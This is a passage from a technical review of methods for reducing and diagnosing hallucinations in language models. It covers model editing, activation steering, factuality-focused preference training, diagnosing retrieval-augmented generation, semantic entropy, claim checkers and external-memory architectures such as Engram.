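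*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the damage to growth in the weights. The size of the weights can grow in proportion to the number of edits if a method ignores earlier edits, and can still grow logarithmically if it only tries to avoid disturbing them. Liu and colleagues' method keeps running totals of all the keys and corrections so far. It uses these to calculate the weights that making every edit at once would have produced, which puts a fixed limit on growth.

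After 10,000 edits with this method, Qwen3-8B scored 70.5% on MMLU, only two points lower than after 1,000. It still gave the new answer to 91% of the edited questions, but to only 49% of paraphrases, and it kept its original answer to just 8.8% of the supposedly unrelated prompts. These prompts are deliberately close to the edited facts, and the figure was already 11.3% after 1,000 edits, so most of the damage occurred early. Even so, Liu and colleagues seem far too generous in describing performance as high on all three measures.

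*More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that early edits can even help later ones. Some recent methods rescale each edit's gradient using the average and spread of all the gradients so far. As edits accumulate, these estimates improve and the updates interfere less. Removing the rescaling made performance collapse immediately. *UltraEdit* (2025), which uses this technique, reports stable performance for up to 2 million edits but does not fully evaluate the edited models at that scale.

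Ordinary fine-tuning may work better than any of these specialised methods. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, noticed that earlier studies had trained on each correction until the model learned it, then moved on to the next. Going through the whole set repeatedly raised FT-M's success on 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B from 75% to 99.7%. Updating the weights on batches of corrections, rather than on one correction at a time, then reduced the harm to general ability. The table gives results after 3,000 edits, with the model generating its answers unaided. RLEdit uses a second network to predict the weight changes.

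| Method | Llama 3 8B: direct question | Llama 3 8B: paraphrases | Llama 3 8B: general ability | Mistral 7B: direct question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | – | – | 57.3% | – |
| MEMIT | 26.2% | 23.3% | 25.7% | 24.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 40.6% | 54.7% | 3.3% |
| UltraEdit | 34.9% | 22.7% | 55.9% | 40.4% |
| RLEdit | 66.7% | 59.4% | 57.4% | 26.1% |
| Fine-tuning in batches | 99.0% | 75.8% | 57.0% | 98.9% |

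The researchers also made 100,000 edits to a model with 72 billion weights. The edited model answered 99.8% of the direct questions and 57.6% of the paraphrases correctly, and its general ability score fell only from 64.8% to 62.5%. This is strong evidence against the claim that editing always ruins a model. But the study did not test the consequences of the edited facts or neighbouring facts, where earlier methods did worst. Each new correction also requires training again on all the accumulated corrections.

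### Steering the model while it runs

Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the model's activations as it produces an answer:

h′ = h + αd

Here h is the vector at some layer, d is a direction associated with truthful answers, and α sets the strength. One way to find d is to subtract the average activations for hallucinated answers from the average for correct ones. Steering takes little compute and is easy to undo, since setting α to zero restores the original model.

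*Detection Without Correction* (2026) describes the best-known steering method, Inference-Time Intervention, which its designers developed to improve accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Steering has a reasonable chance of working on this test because a model may have learned both the misconception and the correction. It can't supply a birthday the model never learned, though it may make the model decline to give one.

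Recent tests on hallucination have been discouraging. *Detection Without Correction* applied directions found by probes in seven models and concluded that detecting a false answer did not make it possible to correct it. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) tried three ways of steering models on medical questions, including the difference between averages, with random neurons and unrelated directions as controls. None of the three reduced hallucination. These results would make sense if probes often pick up reactions to an error rather than its cause.

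Steering also has side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Side effects were widespread and often asymmetric. For example, strengthening one behaviour could amplify a second, while strengthening the second suppressed the first. Similarity between the steering directions explained at most 23% of these effects, so a developer can't assume that a truthfulness direction is safe just because it looks unrelated to other behaviours. The paper offers a method for forecasting likely side effects, which could at least help developers decide what to test first.

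### Training on preferences for factual answers

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

−log σ(β × (g₊ − g₋))

Here g₊ is how much training has raised the log-probability of the answer judged better since the start, and g₋ is the same for the worse one. The function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training separates the two answers. The formula doesn't measure whether an answer is true, so if the people or models judging the pairs preferred fluent, confident answers, training can make hallucination worse.

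In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) label each answer as factual or not. They reverse the preference in any pair where the preferred answer is less factual, and give extra weight to pairs in which only one answer is factual. On Qwen3-8B, the hallucination rate by their measure fell from 42.4% to 8.4%. The method also did better than ordinary DPO across seven models with 1 to 14 billion weights.

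Labelling the answers takes the most work, and the model learns any mistakes in the labels. Some of the false answers in the training data were also synthetic, so a developer should test the trained model on errors that it makes by itself. The developer should also check the number of right answers, because a model could lower its hallucination rate by being vaguer.

*Only Say What You Know* (2026) argues that these methods work less well for long answers, because the model carries everything in its reasoning into the final text without selecting the reliable parts. Preference training can also support editing. Jung, Son and Lim (2026) combine the two in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* because edits tend to fit the exact prompt too closely. They report that edited facts then carry over better to other prompts.

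### Why one set of weights is hard to repair

In a monolithic model, the weights that produce a false answer also help to produce many true ones, so anyone who edits a weight matrix has to test whether other answers have changed. Cohen and colleagues used about 19 to 27 test questions per edit, covering only facts within two steps of the edited fact. At that rate, 100,000 edits would require around two to three million test questions.

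Each edit also corrects only one fact, so editing can't correct every error when new people and events keep adding to the questions a model might get wrong. Meng and colleagues point out that even after a successful edit, a model will still guess plausible new facts that have no basis in evidence.

Training can change that inclination. Chaduvula and colleagues cut the hallucination rate to a fifth without correcting facts individually, and Wei and colleagues cut wrong answers by more than half in their experiments by rewarding the model for abstaining. Shared weights help here because training on a limited set of questions can change how the model answers many others. However, training a model to abstain does not give it the facts it lacks. It may stop inventing Kalai's birthday, but a user who needs the date will still have to find it elsewhere.

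## Moving facts and checks outside the weights

A system can also look up the birthday and give it to the model in the prompt. In retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short, software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question, adds the best matches to the prompt, and has the model answer from them. The search often turns the question and every passage into vectors and picks the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. Some systems add a reranker, a second program that sorts the matches and drops the weaker ones.

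If a page in the collection gives Kalai's birthday, the model doesn't need to have learned it. Errors are also easier to trace, because the system can log the search, the passages it returned and the final prompt as readable text.

### Finding the fault in a retrieval system

*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) separates retrieval failures, in which the search returns nothing from the right document, from generation failures, in which the search finds the evidence but the answer is still wrong. An investigator with access to the log can be more specific:

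1. Search the collection by hand for a correct and current document that answers the question. If there is none, the document is missing, and the model should have abstained.
2. Check whether the system's search returned that document. If not, the search failed.
3. Check whether the relevant passage reached the final prompt. The reranker may have dropped it.
4. Compare each claim in the answer with the passages in the prompt. If a claim distorts a passage, the model misread it. If no passage contains anything like the claim, the model added it.
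5. Test the diagnosis by putting only the right passage in the prompt and asking again. If the answer is still wrong, the model is at fault, even if the search failed too.

Step 3 is harder when several passages contain the answer. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) attributes the error to the model if more than half of those passages reached it. This rule is practical, but the model may have needed one of the missing passages.

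In *Hallucination-Free?*, for example, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested legal research tools that use retrieval. They asked one, Lexis+ AI, to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in prosecutions for morally wrongful acts. The tool relied on a source that defines "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term. A relevant document was probably available, because the tool could search LexisNexis's whole collection of case law. The search failed, most likely because the two phrases look similar.

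Step 4 alone would not have caught this error, since the answer could have matched its source. An outsider also couldn't carry out step 5, because the tool listed the documents it had retrieved but not the exact text it gave the model.

In another case, the search worked but the model misinterpreted the result. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research found the right decision about the online game Second Life, but its answer stated that the court had recognised players' intellectual property rights. The relevant passage of the decision described an announcement by the defendant, the company behind the game.

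### How much retrieval helps

In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues asked three commercial tools 202 legal questions and graded the answers by hand. They counted a response as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or a correct answer without citations. The last two columns show the share of each tool's hallucinations that each cause contributed to. One hallucination could have several causes.

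| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Poor search contributed | Faulty reasoning contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 47% | 28% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 20% | 61% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 34% | 49% |

All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without documents, but they fell well short of what their makers had advertised. LexisNexis, for example, had promised "hallucination-free" linked citations. The tools have changed since then, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest. The causes are more useful because they suggest that no single repair would have worked for every tool. Better search would have helped Lexis+ AI most, while Westlaw's tool often found relevant documents and then drew the wrong conclusion from them.

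Newer models do very well with search on short factual questions. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, cite a score of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search. About 3% of SimpleQA's questions have errors, so little room for improvement remains. Their own test of cited answers in conversation is much harder, and covers research, programming, law and medicine. The table gives failure rates without search, then with it.

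| Model | Hallucination rate, all subjects | Research questions: faulty references | Research questions: unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8%, then 38.2% | 28.1%, then 6.4% | 73.8%, then 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0%, then 30.2% | 38.6%, then 7.0% | 83.9%, then 29.5% |

Search removed most of the faulty references but left many claims that the cited source did not support. One reason is that the models could not open the PDFs they found, so they often cited papers they had not read in full. With search, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on legal questions rose slightly, from 33.5% to 35.6%. These rates don't show how often current models state falsehoods, because they count true claims with bad citations as hallucinations and developers have released stronger models since.

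Retrieving more passages can also make answers worse. *A Systems-Level Analysis* found that better retrieval did not always lead to better answers, perhaps because extra passages make the right one harder to pick out. Suppose that with three passages, the right one is present 80% of the time and the model uses it correctly in 95% of those cases, giving 76% right answers. With 20 passages, the right one might be present 95% of the time but used correctly in only 75% of those cases. Right answers would then fall to about 71%, even though a test of the search alone would show an improvement.

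### Errors that spread through several searches

The log is harder to interpret when an agent runs several searches, each depending on the last. If the first search returns the wrong document, the agent can choose the second search badly, and the third may then look like the source of the error.

In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) tested whether diagnostic methods could find faults planted at known steps. They used questions that needed three searches, corrupted the results of one search, and let the agent continue. They then gave each method the finished log and the correct answer.

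One method attributed each failure to the earliest search whose results did not contain enough of the correct answer. It was right 91% of the time when the fault was at the first step and never when it was later, because it picked the first step in 96% of all failures. Two other methods did better. One used a language model to read the log, and the other repaired one search at a time, keeping the rest fixed, to see whether the answer became right. They still found later faults only 25% to 48% of the time, while picking one of three steps at random would be right a third of the time.

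When the researchers instead altered a single fact in a relevant document at the second step, the repair method found the right step in 59% of 51 failures. A variant that let the agent run new searches after each repair found it in only 14%. This variant began by repairing the first step and rerunning everything after it, which probably often fixed the second step too, so the method wrongly identified the first step as the source of the error. The samples were small, and real investigators would do worse because they wouldn't have the correct answer.

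### When the document and the weights disagree

A model can give a wrong answer even when the right document is in its prompt, because its weights still influence the output. Suppose a document correctly gives 1911 as the year a bridge opened, but the model learned 1921 from a misprint. If the document adds 3 to the score for 1911 and the stored association adds 4 to the score for 1921, the model has a 73% chance of answering 1921 at a temperature of 1. If the misprint is in the document instead, the model can repeat it when the correct date is only weakly stored in the weights. The model has no separate component that checks which source is more reliable.

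Magesh and colleagues suggest that a model may follow its training over a retrieved text when it has seen far more text supporting a general rule than an exception. They did not test this, but one of their examples fits. Ask Practical Law AI described the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws as current, although the US Supreme Court had overturned it in 2022 and all three articles the tool cited discussed the change. The model may have followed its training on decades of older legal writing that treats the standard as law, or it may have misread the articles.

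An investigator can test whether a model is using a document by replacing the relevant fact in it with an invented one and asking the question again. If the answer doesn't change, it probably came from the weights.

Other errors seem to occur because the model follows the documents too superficially. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) used attribution graphs to compare right and wrong answers when relevant evidence was available. In right answers, the model combined evidence through more layers, and the question shaped which evidence it used. In wrong answers, the retrieved text dominated through shallower paths. Instructing the model more forcefully to follow the documents might therefore make some errors worse.

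### Checking whether repeated answers agree

Checks on the output can catch some of the remaining errors. Semantic entropy, the method from Farquhar and colleagues, measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. It has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. The researchers used ten, at a temperature of 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model judges. "15-06" and "June 15th" would form one group.
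3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, −Σ p(c) ln p(c), where p(c) is the probability of group c. If the model's token probabilities are unavailable, the share of answers in each group works about as well.

The answers in this table are invented.

| Question | Ten answers, grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| When is Kalai's birthday? | 15 June (4), 3 July (3), 1 January (2), 9 March (1) | 1.28 | False |
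| Which country's national music is fado? | Portugal (10) | 0 | True |
| How much of their brains do people use? | A tenth (10) | 0 | False |

For the birthday, the entropy is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 1.28. A system could abstain whenever the entropy is above some threshold, such as 0.7. Grouping by meaning matters because the ten answers about Portugal might all be worded differently. Counting each wording separately would then give an entropy of 2.30, the highest possible for ten answers.

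Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over exact wordings. The method sometimes makes mistakes when grouping answers by meaning. In one case it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and marked a correct answer as doubtful.

The method of Farquhar and colleagues does not detect the false answer about the brain, and they say that it does not cover consistent errors of this kind. It can also fail to detect missing facts, since models sometimes produce one particular wrong answer more often than others about a person they have no information on. If a model gives the same wrong date 95% of the time, there is about a 60% chance (0.95^10) that ten samples will all give that date and the entropy will be zero.

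### Checking each claim against other sources

A second model with a search tool can catch consistent errors because it doesn't rely only on the first model's answers. Fan and colleagues built such a checker for HalluHard. It extracts individual claims and their citations from a response. For each claim, it runs up to five rounds of searches, opens full web pages and PDFs, and selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. It then judges whether the cited source exists and whether its content supports the claim.

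On more than 120 claims about research papers, the checker agreed with two human annotators on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of content. The annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of content. An older checker that read only search snippets reached 81.8%, so reading the full text helps. The sample was small because the annotators needed about ten hours to check the claims.

This kind of check fails when the answering model and the checker make the same mistake. If 10% of a model's claims are false and the checker misses a tenth of those at random, 1% of all claims will be false and undetected. But if half of the false claims come from misconceptions that both models learned, and the checker always misses those, the figure rises to 5.5%. Using models from different companies may help, but much of their training text probably comes from the same web pages.

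Search doesn't fully solve this, because the checker may find the same wrong page that caused the first model's error, and that page is a real source that supports the claim.

### Formal checking

In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can check an argument without relying on a language model's judgement. A person or a model writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program then accepts each step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. For example, to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even, a model can write the numbers as 2m + 1 and 2n + 1, which add up to 2(m + n + 1). If the model wrote the sum as 2(m + n) + 1, the proof assistant would reject it, however convincing the surrounding explanation was.

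The remaining risk is that the model mistranslates the question. If it had formalised "the sum of two even numbers is even", a correct proof would pass but prove the wrong theorem. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the question.

Running computer code is a weaker version of this check. Fan and colleagues give an example of a hallucination in which code imports "dataframe" from NumPy, a Python library that has nothing by that name. Running that code would expose the error immediately. But code that runs can still do the wrong thing, and a fact such as Kalai's birthday can't be proved from axioms.

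### Models with a separate memory

Retrieval usually adds documents to a model that is already trained, and whose weights still hold many facts. Some researchers instead train models that keep part of their knowledge in a separate memory. Three such designs differ mainly in how the model finds an entry in that memory.

| Design | What moves out of the main weights | What selects the entry | Can a person read the entry? |
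|---|---|---|---|
| Limited memory language model | Facts about named people, places and things | A query that the model writes | Yes |
| Hierarchical memory banks | Rarer knowledge, grouped by topic | The topic of the question | No |
| Engram | Information tied to short word sequences | The last two or three tokens | No |

The first design comes from Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. They used a language model to extract 54.6 million facts from Wikipedia in a form such as "Napoleon, birth date: August 15th, 1769". They then inserted database lookups into the training text and excluded the returned values from the training loss. The model trained on this text therefore learned to look up Napoleon's birth date, but training did not reward memorising it.

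The models wrote short biographies, and the test measured the share of claims that a trusted source supported. For a model with 382 million weights, the share rose from 14.0% with ordinary training to 31.9% with the database, close to the 34.0% of Llama 2 7B, which is about 18 times as large. With the database switched off, the share fell to 12.8%. Deleting database entries made the model forget the chosen facts without harming its other abilities.

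This is the easiest of the three designs to trace and correct, because an investigator can read the query and the value it returned. The system rejects matches below a similarity threshold, so a lookup can return nothing. But a query might still match a similar but wrong entry, such as one for another person named Kalai. More than two-thirds of the claims in the biographies remained unsupported. A larger model would probably do better, though nobody has shown this. The database also covers only simple facts about named entities.

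In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025), Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues moved knowledge into banks of extra weights. They grouped 3.2 billion web documents into topics and subtopics, and gave each group its own block of weights. The system finds the topic closest to the question and adds the matching blocks to the model's feedforward layers.

The gains were largest on rare facts. When asked for the atomic numbers of the elements that its training data mentioned least, a model with 1.4 billion weights was right 17% of the time without the memory and 83% with it. On a broader set of knowledge tests, the memory raised the score from 46.9% to 52.4%, while retrieving Wikipedia passages raised it to 49.2%. The comparison used simple retrieval and models with no post-training, so a modern retrieval system might have done better.

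They also blocked the best-matching sixteenth of the bank for a smaller model, and its accuracy on atomic numbers fell from 70% to 20%, so the knowledge was mostly in the expected part of the bank. But even the most specific blocks in these models correspond to around 780,000 documents each on average. Tracing an error to a block narrows the search but still leaves many facts that share the same weights.

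DeepSeek's Engram works at a much smaller scale. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a table in which the model looks up entries at each token, using the last two or three tokens as the key. After "Princess of Wales", for example, the model fetches the vectors stored for that phrase's last tokens. It multiplies them by a gate between 0 and 1, which is close to 0 if the vectors don't fit the context.

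In a model with 26.7 billion weights, replacing some of the experts with an Engram table of 5.7 billion weights raised accuracy on MMLU from 57.4% to 60.4%. The gains on direct recall were smaller, from 48.8% to 50.7% on TriviaQA and from 19.2% to 19.4% on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects. Cheng and colleagues did not measure hallucination.

With the table switched off, the model kept only 29–44% of its performance on factual tests but 81–93% on reading comprehension. The paper concludes that the table is the main store of factual knowledge. That may be too strong, since the rest of the model had learned to rely on the table and could fail without it even if many of the facts were also stored elsewhere in the model.

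An investigator can work out exactly which Engram entries the model used but can't read facts from them. The key used to look up an entry also identifies a word sequence rather than a fact. If a question ends with a person's name, its last three tokens can be the same whether it is about a birthday or an employer, so the rest of the model has to tell the two apart.

*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to correct facts in such a table despite this. The method generates several wordings of a question, finds the change to the fetched memory that would produce the new answer, and spreads that change over the entries involved. It penalises changes to common entries more heavily, because many unrelated texts use them. For example, if the total change needed is 1 and the penalty is four times as high for a common entry as for a rare one, then with small penalties the common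 entry changes by about 0.2 and the rare one by about 0.8.

On a standard editing test, 99.5% of edits succeeded on the original question and 97.0% on new wordings, where the best competing methods reached 67.1%. The score on facts that should not change fell slightly, from 86.8% before editing to 85.2%. On multi-step questions that used the edited facts, accuracy was nearly three times that of the strongest alternative. Most edits to ordinary feedforward layers have done much worse. The method could soon matter in practice, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next use this kind of memory.

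### What the main weights still decide

Moving facts out of the weights can remove the difficulty for narrow questions. For example, a developer could send every birthday question to an ordinary database, so the model would have no chance to guess.

Most requests are too varied for this, so the difficulty mostly shifts to deciding what to look up and what to believe. In ordinary retrieval systems and limited memory models, the model usually writes the query, or at least interprets the result, using the same weights that hold its language skill. Engram and the memory banks use fixed rules to choose an entry, but the main weights still determine how that entry affects the answer.

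The shift is still worthwhile, because a missing page or a wrong database entry is far easier to fix than a fact spread across the weights. But when the prompt contains the right passage and the answer is still wrong, the investigator must again look for the cause inside the model.
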